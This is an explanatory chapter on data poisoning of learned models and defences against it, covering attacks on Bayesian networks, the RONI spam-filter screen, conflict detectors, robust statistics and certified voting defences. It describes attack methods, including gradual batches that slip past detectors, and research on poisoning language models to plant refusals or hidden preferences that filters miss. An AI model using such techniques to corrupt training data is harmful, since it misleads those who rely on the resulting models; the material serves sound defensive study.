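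Simple arithmetic suggests that adding false records also misleads learning methods that use scores. A common score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), favours a new link if the link raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than half of $\ln N$ for each extra probability in the tables, where $N$ is the number of records. In the earlier file of 10,000 patients, 22 false records of women with a rare disease were enough for PC to link sex to the disease. BIC favours the link after 36, which is about 60% more but still less than 0.4% of the file. As with PC, a larger file with the same share of false records makes the false link more certain, because the required gain in log-likelihood grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

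In benchmarks, random damage to the data affects some methods more than others. In *CausalArena* (2026), outliers lowered the scores of PC and GIES, a score-based search, by about 30% each, from 0.33 to 0.23 and from 0.51 to 0.36. NOTEARS, which treats the search for a graph as a smooth optimisation problem, fell from 0.30 to 0.14, but a neural-network version of it fell only from 0.36 to 0.32. Nobody chose these outliers to create or remove a particular link, so the results don't show which method would best resist someone who did.

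### A test procedure

The Chest Clinic experiments and the later attacks suggest how to test a network before anyone relies on it. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kim, 2026) offers a good model for the procedure from a related problem, estimating a treatment's average effect from records pooled across several sites. The analyst lists the false records that would pass routine checks and limits how many can come from each contributor, each site and all sites together. The audit then gives the largest possible change in the estimate for each number of added records, and the smallest number that would reverse a decision.

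In Kim's main example, the treatment has a true effect of 0.5. Two added records made the estimate negative when Kim held the supporting statistical models fixed, but it took four when Kim refitted everything after each addition. A tester who doesn't refit can therefore miscount the records needed to change a result. Testing a Bayesian network accurately means relearning both the graph and the tables after each change.

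For the hospital, whose outsider can add 200 records to 10,000, the test could go like this:

1. *Fix the limits.* List the kinds of record that the outsider could submit, the most he could add in total, and the links and queries that matter. For each query, state how large a change is acceptable. Do this before looking at any results, so that nobody can adjust the limits to suit them.
2. *Measure the clean variation.* Draw several hundred bootstrap samples from records that the outsider couldn't have reached. Learn a network from each, and note how often each link appears and how much each query varies. Repeat this with smaller samples drawn without replacement, because repeated records can create false links.
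3. *Run a random control.* Add up to 200 records picked at random from the list in step 1, learn the network again, and repeat this many times.
4. *Search for the worst additions.* For each pair of variables that matters, try every combination of values, starting with the rarest. Add records gradually and relearn the whole network as you go. Then search for additions that move the important queries, whether or not they change a link.
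5. *Record two kinds of damage.* Count the links that appear, disappear or change direction, and measure the change in each query on a separate set of sound cases. Note the smallest number of records that breaks each limit.

Step 4 needs a different search if the adversary has other powers. If he can modify records, the tester should move patients between cells, as the 2018 team did. If he can withhold values, the tester should hide values selectively.

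Testers often summarise changes to a graph by the structural Hamming distance, which *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) defines as the number of edges that must change to make one graph match another. They should compare equivalence classes before counting reversed arrows, because the version of PC in the 2018 study picks any undetermined directions at random, so two runs on identical data could differ even without an attack.

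The first two sets of runs make the attack results easier to interpret. If a link appears in 98% of the clean samples and nearly all the control runs but vanishes after three chosen changes, those changes have exposed a real weakness. If the link appears in only 55% of the clean samples, the hospital shouldn't have relied on it even before the attack. The comparison is only as reliable as the clean records. Kim describes the audit as an assessment of what could happen, not a forensic test of whether someone has already poisoned the data.

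A hospital doesn't know the true graph of its patients' diseases, so it can't tell directly whether an attack makes the network less accurate. It can get a partial answer by simulating patients from a network it considers plausible and attacking those data. *A bias injection technique to assess the resilience of causal discovery* takes this approach with controlled amounts of bias. Even moderate bias made algorithms miss causal links, especially those between sensitive attributes and the outcomes of decisions. An average over all links could hide such a failure, so the hospital should report results for the links that matter most. It can run these tests with bnlearn, an R package whose manual on R-universe shows how to learn a graph and then its tables in a few lines, which can be put in a loop.

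In Kim's audit, the analyst can find the exact worst case by sorting the candidate records when the supporting models stay fixed, because the estimate is then an average of one score per record. Sorting doesn't work for PC, because a false record may have no effect until a dozen others are added, and then several arrows may change at once. The search in step 4 therefore gives an upper limit on the number of false records an attacker needs, and the hospital should leave a margin below it.

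*Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) considers how much the answer to a query can change if the graph is fixed but every entry in the tables can change by a stated amount. Finding the exact limit is computationally hard for Bayesian networks in general, but there is an efficient method for networks shaped like a binary tree, which works from the bottom of the tree to the top. A hospital with a small enough network of that shape could replace part of the search with a proof, if it can first work out how much 200 records could change each entry.

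## Screening records before training

Data sanitization removes suspect records before training, whereas robust learning keeps them and uses a method that a few bad records can't sway much. The most direct sign of a bad record is that a model does worse after training on it. Barreno and colleagues used this sign in a screen called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which they tested on SpamBayes, a spam filter they already knew how to break.

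### The attacks on SpamBayes

SpamBayes gives each word a score, roughly the chance that a message containing it is spam. It combines the scores of all the words in a message and compares the result with two thresholds to label the message as spam, legitimate or unsure.

An attacker can exploit a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail by sending spam full of ordinary words. The messages are correctly labeled as spam, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. A user who loses enough mail will probably switch the filter off and then see all the attacker's advertisements. Barreno and colleagues call this a dictionary attack. They tested it with the Aspell spelling dictionary and with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and misspellings. They also tested an "optimal" attack that uses every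 word the filter could encounter, though no real attacker could send a list that long.

In a focused attack, the attacker wants to block one particular message, such as a customer's order to a rival firm. He guesses as many of its words as he can and puts them in his spam.

### How RONI works

RONI starts from mail that the user already trusts and tests each new message before the filter trains on it:

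1. Set aside 50 trusted messages, half of them spam, for calibration.
2. From the other trusted messages, draw a training set of 100 and a separate quiz set of 100. Do this three times.
3. For each pair of sets, train one filter on the training set and another on the same set plus the candidate message.
4. Run both filters on the quiz set. Count how many correct answers the candidate gained or lost, separately for spam and legitimate mail, and average each count over the three pairs.
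5. Put every calibration message through steps 3 and 4, to find out how much an ordinary message changes the results.
6. Reject the candidate if either of its changes is more than three standard deviations below the median for the calibration messages.

For example, if the calibration messages have a median change of zero and a standard deviation of half a correct answer, RONI rejects any message that reduces the filter's correct answers by more than 1.5 on average.

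In the tests, attack messages made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages, or roughly ten. RONI rejected every dictionary message. The table shows how much legitimate mail SpamBayes then classified correctly.

| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Every word | 4.6% | 95% |

The small training sets help explain this success. One attack message added to 100 others is about 1% of the set, the same share as ten attack messages in the full inbox, so each test shows roughly what the whole attack would do.

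RONI also rejected 2.8% of the legitimate mail and 3.1% of the spam in a set with no attack messages. At those rates, it would reject about 29 non-attack messages in an inbox of 1,000 with ten attack messages, so three out of four rejections would be mistakes. These mistakes did little damage. The filter even caught more spam after RONI screened the attack-free set, 87% instead of 80%, which suggests that training on some non-attack messages makes the filter less accurate. The added training time was a bigger problem. RONI trains several filters for each message, and the researchers' unoptimised version made training roughly 100 times slower.

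### Harm that the quiz set can't show

RONI did much worse against focused attacks. When the attacker knew every word of the target message, the unscreened filter never classified it correctly. With RONI, the filter classified 21% of the targets correctly and marked 13% as unsure, but still labeled 66% as spam. RONI had rejected only a quarter of the attack messages.

The quiz set is a sample of past mail. A dictionary message affects nearly all legitimate mail, so the damage shows up in the quiz results. A focused message affects one future message, so the filters trained with and without it get the same quiz results unless some quiz messages share many words with that future message. A stricter threshold would mostly reject more sound messages, because the attack message looks harmless on this test.

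The hospital in the earlier example would have the same problem. The outsider hid a rare disease by adding 31 false records to 10,000 sound ones, of which only 45 combined the disease with its distinctive pattern of findings. A random quiz set of 100 patients has about a 64% chance of including none of those 45. Even a quiz set made up entirely of such patients wouldn't help if the hospital tested each false record separately against all 10,000. One false record changes the count for the pattern from 45–15 in favor of the disease to 45–16, so the network still gives the right diagnosis. The hospital would have to test the clinic's whole upload at once, on a quiz set that includes enough patients with the disease. It can do this because it knows which diagnosis it wants to protect, whereas an email user can't include next month's most important message in a quiz set.

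RONI can also reject true records because they are new. Barreno and colleagues describe a user who correctly labels a new kind of spam that resembles some legitimate mail. Training on it makes the filter worse at classifying old messages, so RONI may reject it, and the filter then learns about the new spam more slowly. They found this effect hard to quantify. RONI could reject the records of a hospital's first patients with a new disease for the same reason, since their findings may resemble those of a familiar disease. Someone should therefore examine rejected records before deleting them.

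### Two layers for a Bayesian network

In 2019, Alsuwat and colleagues adapted RONI to learned Bayesian networks by testing whole batches and looking for changes in the graph instead of lost accuracy. The defender starts with validated records and the network $B_1$ that the PC algorithm learns from them. When a batch arrives from an untrusted source, the first layer runs PC on the validated records and the batch together, then calculates the distance between the new graph and $B_1$. An added or missing link usually counts for 4 points and a reversed arrow for 2, but either counts for 8 if it affects a v-structure. If the distance is above zero, the defender holds back the whole batch and checks it separately.

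The size of the distance doesn't affect this decision, so a single reversed arrow is enough to stop a batch. That could cause false alarms, because Hugin's version of PC picks an arrow's direction at random when it can't determine it.

A patient attacker can avoid the first layer for a while by sending a few false records in each batch, too few to change the graph. The second layer therefore examines each record individually with a data-conflict measure. For a record $c$ with the values $v_1, \ldots, v_n$, this is

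$$\mathrm{Conf}(c, B_1) = \log_2 \frac{P(v_1)\,P(v_2)\cdots P(v_n)}{P(v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_n)}$$

with all the probabilities taken from $B_1$. The top of the fraction is the probability that the record would have if its values were unrelated, and the bottom is its probability according to the network. A positive result means that the values fit together worse than unrelated ones would. The second layer holds back every record with a positive score or a probability of zero, and the rest join the validated set.

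Suppose that $B_1$ has only two variables, with half of all patients smoking and lung cancer affecting 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers. Lung cancer then affects 5.5% of all patients.

| Patient | Probability in the network | Probability if unrelated | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker with cancer | 5% | 2.75% | −0.86 |
| Smoker without cancer | 45% | 47.25% | +0.07 |
| Non-smoker with cancer | 0.5% | 2.75% | +2.46 |
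| Non-smoker without cancer | 49.5% | 47.25% | −0.07 |

The measure picks out non-smokers with cancer, who are unusual, but it also gives a slightly positive score to smokers without cancer, who make up 45% of all patients. If the hospital deleted every record with a positive score, all the remaining smokers would have cancer. Alsuwat and colleagues send these records for checking instead of deleting them, but somebody would have to check nearly half the records. A threshold of 1 instead of 0 would leave only the non-smokers with cancer to check.

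A bigger network has the same problem to a lesser degree. According to the standard probability tables of the Chest Clinic network, about 15% of genuine patients have a positive score, or 300 in a batch of 2,000. The measure is still useful for ranking records, and it takes little computation. *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, by Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, considers it for a different task, checking whether an AI system's output is acceptable in its current context.

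Alsuwat and colleagues tested both layers on their attacks against the Chest Clinic network. When the attacker sent all his records at once, the first layer detected all six attacks. When he spread them over four batches, the early batches didn't change the graph and got past the first layer, but the second layer found conflicting records in them. The team reports more than 200 experiments with such gradual attacks.

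The second layer, however, can't detect a suspicious combination of two variables if $B_1$ treats them as independent, because every combination of their values then has a conflict score of exactly zero. In the earlier file of 10,000 patients, it took 22 false records of women with a rare disease to link the disease to sex. An attacker who sends only 21 gets them all past both layers, because the graph doesn't change. One more record of a woman with the disease, who may be a real patient, then creates the link. The first layer stops the batch containing her record, but the 21 false records are already in the validated set. Other variables in the false records might still reveal the attack, but the attacker can fill those in with typical values.

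### When the earlier records are already bad

Both layers check new records against old ones, so they also preserve any errors in the old ones. One example is the earlier file in which a data provider hid the entries of 455 smokers with cancer so that PC would find no link between smoking and cancer.

Suppose a clinic now sends 2,000 accurate records, half of them from smokers, with cancer in 100 of the smokers and 10 of the non-smokers. In the combined file, $\chi^2$ for smoking and cancer is about 43. The link reappears, so the first layer holds back the batch that would have corrected the model. Alsuwat and colleagues recognised this problem and were still working on how to tell an attack from new data that show the original model to be unrepresentative.

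Filters for image data can fail when their reference set contains even one bad record. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, discuss earlier tests of five defences that compare new images with a set of supposedly clean ones. Poisoning less than 1% of that set made all five ineffective. One defence used 100 reference images, and a single poisoned image among them made it perform worse than random selection.

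Visual inspection is a poor way to keep poisoned images out. In the same earlier research, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had slight alterations but correct labels. If 1% of a file is poisoned in this way and a defender picks 100 images at random as a reference set, the chance of including at least one poisoned image is 63%. If annotators first remove the 14% of poisoned images they can spot, the chance is still about 58%.

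A hospital would do better to build its reference set from records that the adversary couldn't have reached. When a batch triggers an alarm, the hospital should also recheck the records it accepted earlier, because all the false records may have arrived before that batch, as they did in some of the gradual Chest Clinic attacks.

### Tracking beliefs from batch to batch

In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Latent Variables in Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alzahrani, Alsuwat and Alsuwat (2024) proposed a detector that measures the certainty of a network's estimates for pairs of variables. They add a latent (unrecorded) variable between each pair and use it to track a beta distribution for each combination of the pair's values. As in the link-strength measure, a tall, narrow distribution means that many records support an estimate. The peak normally rises as records accumulate. If it drops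 when a new batch arrives, the defender rejects the batch and checks it separately.

The detector was tested on 15 batches of 2,000 simulated Chest Clinic patients, with attacks intended to add or remove links. It raised two alarms for each of the four kinds of attack, and the paper concludes that it is accurate and has a low false-positive rate.

The reported numbers give some reason for doubt. For patients who had visited Asia and had tuberculosis, the peak was 1,083 after two batches and fell to 964 after the third. The formula implies that the number of such patients rose from two in 4,000 to six in 6,000, so the alarm was a response to four patients. Even three would have caused a drop, and the network's standard tables predict an average of one per batch, so about 8% of clean batches would bring three or more by chance. The increase is also an odd sign of this attack, which was supposed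 to remove the link between travel and tuberculosis, because more patients with both would strengthen that link.

The detector's validated records are batches it has already cleared itself, so any poisoned batch it misses becomes part of the standard for judging later ones. Alzahrani and colleagues leave two harder cases to future work: attacks spread over longer periods and attacks that use very few records.

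A real change in the population can also trigger an alarm. Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues, in *Modeling Concept Drift in the Context of Discrete Bayesian Networks*, use latent variables to detect real changes in the relationships between variables over time. If tuberculosis became more common among travellers, such a detector might respond as it would to false records. A hospital could compare the batch with records from an independent source, since a real increase should appear in both.

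### Filters for neural networks

Retraining a large neural network for every candidate record would take far too long, so many filters examine the network's internal representations of its training examples. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, explains that poisoned images often leave a detectable trace in these representations. One method estimates the mean and spread of the clean images in a way that outliers can't easily distort, then rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, which makes unusual images easier to find. Some newer methods try to repair suspect images instead of discarding them. The survey stresses that results depend heavily on the defender's resources, including trusted validation data.

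Other filters use the training loss on each record, but they differ on whether a low or high loss is suspicious. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that image networks usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so poisoned examples tend to have a low loss. Some clean examples have an equally low loss, however, so no fixed cut-off separates the two precisely. An earlier proposal for language models was to remove records with a *high* loss. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 training examples, 1% of them poisoned to make the language model Llama-7B refuse certain requests. Removing the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as removing a random half would. The paper suggests that the poisoned refusals didn't stand out because the model had already learned to refuse requests.

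A filter that removes nearly all the poisoned records may still fail to stop the attack. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter for recordings of spoken commands. In most tests it removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings, and it never removed more than 8% of the clean ones. But a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate. In one test, removing 99% of the poisoned recordings left 54, so removing 98% would have left 108. A defender therefore needs to know how many poisoned records remain, as well as what percentage the filter removed.

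Han and colleagues get better results by giving their filter, SAGE, some confirmed examples of poison. They first train a network on unrelated images so that it places similar images close together. For each unchecked image $i$, SAGE then measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ to every verified image $j$ and calculates

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 and there are three verified images, a poisoned one with a similarity of 0.9 and two clean ones with 0.7 and 0.6. The score is then 0.84, which suggests that the image is poisoned. SAGE fits nothing to the verified images, so a small set can't cause overfitting.

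On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the attacker poisoned 500 training images to make the model misclassify one chosen test image. SAGE found at least 480 of them in every such experiment while discarding less than 2% of the training data, and the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. SAGE also did well against backdoor attacks. The only competing method that reduced the success of these attacks much further discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%. The main practical difficulty is that SAGE needs confirmed poison, and a defender who hasn't yet discovered an attack may have none.

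Results from one collection of images may not carry over to another. In *SoK*, a review of defences against backdoors, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined 183 papers and found that over 73% of the defences had been tried on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits. They then ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 defences. Spectral Signatures, an early filter based on internal representations, often preserved the model's accuracy but didn't stop the attacks. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, only Meta-Sift, which selects a clean subset of the data, worked well. It kept the attacks' success rate at or below 1%, with model accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%.

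### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker who knows how a screen works can often run it himself and send only the records that pass. For example, he could score his false records with the conflict measure on his own network and drop those that score positive. He might then need more records, but the defender would no longer see the signs that earlier tests relied on. A fair test of a screen therefore has to let the attacker adapt to it.

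Many tests of defences don't include an adaptive attacker, who designs an attack to get past the defence being tested. Abad and colleagues found that an adaptive attacker was considered for only about 58% of the defences in their review, and they warn that considering one isn't enough to show that a defence works. Han and colleagues report results for SAGE against seven attacks that had all been published earlier, so none was designed to get past it. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for collections of captioned images that sets how much to remove without an estimate of how much is poisoned. The filter suppressed attacks in 19 configurations, but the paper lists adaptive attacks and false alarms on entirely clean data among its main limits.

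A mathematical guarantee could cover every attack of a stated kind, including those by attackers who know the filter. *RPP* (2026) claims the first such guarantee for detecting poisoned training records in backdoor attacks. The method doesn't cover backdoors planted by altering the model directly.

Some poison may leave too little evidence in individual records for current filters to find. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that gives language models a hidden preference through apparently harmless text. One filter, a language model told exactly how the poison was made, caught every poisoned record in the standard attacks used for comparison, but less than 6% of those in the new attack. Filters flagged a similar share of clean records, so these detections were little better than chance. None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the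 attack.

These experiments gave the attacker a big advantage, because most of the training sets consisted entirely of poisoned records. Draganov and colleagues found that the attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned records, not their number. An attacker who controls only a small share of a training set may therefore achieve much less, even if no filter can find the poisoned records.

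## Choosing a learning method that tolerates bad records

Bad records can get past a screen such as RONI, so the learning method may have to tolerate some. Suppose a file holds ten readings, nine of 50 and a bad one of 10,000. Their mean is 1,045, which is far from every reading. Their median is 50, and it would still be 50 if the bad reading were a billion.

### How far a few records can move an estimate

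One way statisticians measure this tolerance is the breakdown point, the smallest share of the records that an adversary must control to push an estimate as far as he likes. He can do this to the mean of ten readings by controlling just one, so its breakdown point is 10%, and it falls towards zero as the number of readings grows. To do the same to the median, he must control five of the ten. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest readings tolerates one bad reading but not two.

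The influence function describes the effect of a very small amount of contamination. Write $T(P)$ for the estimate when the data come from the distribution $P$, and mix in a share $\epsilon$ of records that all have the value $x$. Writing $\delta_x$ for the distribution that always gives $x$, the influence of $x$ is

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(P)}{\epsilon}$$

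The influence of a false value $x$ on the mean equals $x$ minus the true mean, so it has no upper limit. Its influence on the median is $\pm 1/(2p)$, where $p$ is the density of the data at the median. Only the side of the median on which $x$ falls matters. If the readings follow a bell curve, replacing 1% of them with false values moves the median by at most about 0.0125 standard deviations.

An estimate with a high breakdown point can still be inaccurate. An adversary who controls 40% of the readings can't move the median arbitrarily far, but he can move it by almost one standard deviation. Even when nobody attacks, the median needs about 57% more readings than the mean to be equally precise on bell-shaped data.

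### Records with many variables

An analyst could take the median of each variable separately, but the small errors in those medians can add up. Suppose each patient's record has 100 unrelated measurements, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the risk score is their sum. Genuine scores then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. An attacker fills 10% of the file with records that have a 1 in every field. No single entry looks unusual, and the fake records are about as far from the centre as genuine ones, at a distance of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Yet they raise the average score from 0 to 10. They raise each median by only about 0.14, but the sum of the 100 medians rises by about 14, which is more than the rise in the average score.

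The false records stand out in one direction. Each has a score of 100, ten standard deviations above the genuine average, and together they raise the variance of the score from 100 to 990. But the analyst doesn't know in advance which of the infinitely many combinations of variables to check.

Statisticians had long known of estimates whose error doesn't grow with the number of variables, but these took far too long to compute. In 2016 two teams published fast methods. One, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, searches for a direction in which the data vary too much, removes or down-weights the records responsible, and repeats. It relies on an assumption about how much genuine records vary, so its protection is limited by how well the analyst understands the clean data.

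### Penalties and priors

Another way to limit the influence of a few records is to make the learner rely on something besides the data. Regularisation does this by adding a penalty $\lambda J(f)$ to the training loss, where $J(f)$ measures how complex or implausible the hypothesis $f$ is and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues proposed this as a defence against every class of poisoning attack in their taxonomy, though they called the proposal speculative. They reasoned that a smoother hypothesis has less complexity to exploit, and that a learner with more prior information depends less on fitting the data exactly. Against targeted attacks they also suggested randomising the decision boundary, which makes the attacker do more work but raises the learner's ordinary error rate.

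Suppose the analyst of the ten readings expected a value near 50 and penalises departures from it as strongly as 90 extra readings of 50 would. The estimate falls from 1,045 to 149.5, but a bad reading of a million would still raise it above 10,000. The penalty divides each record's influence by ten without limiting it, so the breakdown point doesn't change.

Genuine records lose influence too, as Barreno and colleagues acknowledged. If the ten readings were all genuine and averaged 80, the estimate would be 53. It would take 90 such readings to move the estimate halfway from 50 to 80.

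Priors work better for a Bayesian network's tables, because no record can add more than one to a count. If a row has $n$ real records and the prior counts as $s$ imaginary ones, then $k$ false records can't move the estimate by more than

$$\frac{k}{n + s + k}$$

The table below compares two priors on a row with ten real records. Beta(10,90) stands for 100 imaginary records, ten of them positive.

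| Prior | 1 of 10 positive | The same, plus 5 false positives | 4 of 10 positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 16.7% | 41.2% | 41.7% |
| Beta(10,90) | 10.0% | 13.9% | 12.7% |

The stronger prior nearly cancels the attack in the third column, but it also nearly cancels the genuine evidence in the last one, because it discounts true and false positives alike. An analyst should therefore use a strong prior only where outside knowledge justifies it, such as a published disease rate or another hospital's records. A prior calculated from the uploaded records gives no protection, because those records include the attacker's.

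Protecting against a large allowance requires a very strong prior. In the hospital example, 45 patients with the distinctive pattern had the rare disease and 15 had the common condition, a lead of only 30. To withstand all 200 of the outsider's records, the hospital would need to add more than 340 imaginary patients, in the same proportions, to the 60 real ones. The network's answer for this pattern would then come from the medical literature rather than from its training data, which may be the right choice for a disease this rare.

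### Independence tests that allow for false records

The graph needs different protection because PC uses statistical tests to decide which variables to link. For measurements such as blood pressure, those tests often use correlations, and a single absurd record can create a correlation where there was none. If 100 patients have two unrelated measurements, adding one record that is 20 standard deviations above average on both raises the ordinary correlation from zero to about 0.8. A rank correlation, which replaces each value with its place in the order, rises only to about 0.03.

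Ranks don't help with yes-or-no variables, which have no extreme values. The 22 false records that linked sex to a rare disease looked like ordinary patients. For these variables, the analyst can check whether any 200 added records, the most the adversary is allowed, could reverse the test's result. In the file of 10,000 patients where cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers, $\chi^2$ is about 390. Adding 200 non-smokers with cancer, the most damaging choice, lowers it to about 101, so the adversary can't hide the link. By the same standard, the link between sex and the rare disease is undecided, and so is the one between a visit to Asia and tuberculosis in the Chest Clinic network. A test that tolerates 200 false records has to leave weak links undecided, even when they are real.

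### A traffic detector built on robust statistics

In an early trial of robust statistics, the Berkeley group studied a detector that monitored traffic volume on 54 links of Abilene, an American research network, for signs of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Normal traffic varied mainly in a few of these directions, so the detector treated them as normal and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic fell outside them.

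The attacker planned to flood one route through the network. During the week when the training data was collected, he sent extra traffic, called chaff, along that route in irregular amounts. This increased the variance of traffic on the route until PCA included that variation in its model of normal traffic, so little of the later flood registered as abnormal. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) class this as a targeted integrity attack in *Integrity Attack Case Study*.

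An attacker who could see only the traffic at his own entry point raised the share of missed floods from 3.67% to 28%, while adding just 10% to the average traffic on the links. Rubinstein calls this a sevenfold increase in *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*. The group later reported that its attacks had an eight- to tenfold effect.

In a test of a more gradual attack, the detector retrained every week after discarding whatever it had flagged, while the attacker increased his chaff by between 1% and 15% a week. At 5% or 15%, the detector missed significantly more floods within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks but were harder to spot. Letting PCA keep more directions didn't help.

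The researchers then replaced PCA with a more robust variant called PCA-GRID. It looks for directions in which the readings have a large median absolute deviation (the median distance from their own median). A few extreme time slots affect this measure much less than they affect variance. The researchers combined PCA-GRID with a more robust alarm threshold and named the result Antidote. Against the same attacks, Antidote roughly halved the attacker's success. Half of 28% would still be nearly four times the rate at which PCA missed floods without an attack. Joseph and colleagues also report a significantly lower false-positive rate under poisoning. But Antidote was less effective than the original detector on clean data, and later researchers found PCA-GRID sensitive to the choice of threshold.

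### Voting by separate models

Antidote's results come from trying particular attacks, so a cleverer one might do better. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave the first such proof for arbitrary additions and deletions of training records. Their method trains many models and lets them vote:

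1. Calculate a number, called a hash, from the contents of each record, and use it to assign the record to one of $k$ groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Give a new input to all $k$ models and return the answer with the most votes.

Each record's group depends only on the record itself. If it depended on the record's position in the file, inserting one record could move every later record into a different group. Training on the same group must also produce the same model every time, so Levine and Feizi sort each group and fix the random seed.

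An added record therefore reaches one model and changes one vote at most. Suppose 250 models vote on an input, 160 for the winning answer, 70 for the runner-up and 20 for others. Each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. After 44 added records, the worst possible result is 116 to 114. A 45th could produce a tie, and a 46th could reverse the answer. In general, if the winner $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the number of changes that can't alter the answer is

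$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + t_{c'}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if the rival $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. This gives 44 if the runner-up wins ties and 45 if it doesn't.

A modified record may count as two changes, because changing its contents can change its hash, which removes it from one group and adds it to another. A certificate for 44 changes therefore covers only 22 modified records. The certificate also covers deletions, including true records that a data provider withholds.

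The proof also covers records already in the file, so if an attacker has added 44, removing them wouldn't change the answer. But it doesn't show that the answer is right. If most of the models learned the same mistake from a misread scan, the vote would certify that mistake. Each certificate also applies to only one input, because the vote on another may be closer, such as 120 to 110. An attacker limited to a fixed number of changes can direct them all at whichever input he chooses.

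According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the certificate also holds for an input that carries a backdoor trigger, provided the trigger would have no effect without poisoned training records.

### The cost in accuracy

A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so a larger one requires more groups, which leaves each model fewer records to learn from. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The certified figure is the number of records added or deleted at which half of the test images still get a correct, certified answer.

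| Images | Models | Training images per model | Changes certified | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 20 | 89.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 4 | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% |

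A model can learn to read digits from a few dozen examples, so the vote among models tolerates changes equal to nearly 1% of the MNIST training set. Learning to classify photographs takes far more examples. On CIFAR-10, the best result is a tolerance of nine changes in 50,000 records, and increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowered accuracy and weakened the certificate.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) generalises this pattern. It conjectures that if a learner needs at least $n$ records to predict accurately, the largest number of poisoned records that any defence can tolerate in a file of $N$ records is roughly proportional to $N/n$. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Defenders would then gain more from finding a learner that needs fewer records than from improving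 the voting.

Other voting schemes let the groups overlap. Some train each model on a random sample and give a probabilistic guarantee. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) keeps the guarantee exact by cutting the file into smaller pieces and giving each model several of them. All of these schemes assume that poisoned records are few compared with the whole file, an assumption that the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) attributes to majority voting in general.

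Certificates get much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn what images look like from the whole training set without labels, and use its own group's labels only for the final step. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 392 changed labels at 89.0% accuracy. In a test with only the digits 1 and 7, every image the vote classified correctly was certifiably safe against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007, probably because the two digits look so different that the models needed little information from the labels.

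### Certificates from 2026

Levine and Feizi's proof pessimistically assumes that a single bad record is enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the smallest number of changed labels that would switch each model's vote to each alternative answer. They then look for the combination of switched votes that would change the overall result with the fewest changed labels.

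Suppose three models all vote for A, and switching their votes to B would take one, six and eight changed labels respectively. An attacker must switch two of the three votes to change the result. The older proof guarantees the result against only one changed label, because it assumes that two changed labels could switch two votes. The attacker actually needs at least 1 + 6 = 7, so the result is safe against six changed labels.

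With 10 models, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified the median CIFAR-10 test image against up to 26.5% more changed labels than the older method did with 1,000. Using fewer models also reduces the cost of training. But the result doesn't cover added records, and the exact calculation applies to an idealised network of infinite width. For ordinary networks, the researchers had to use looser bounds.

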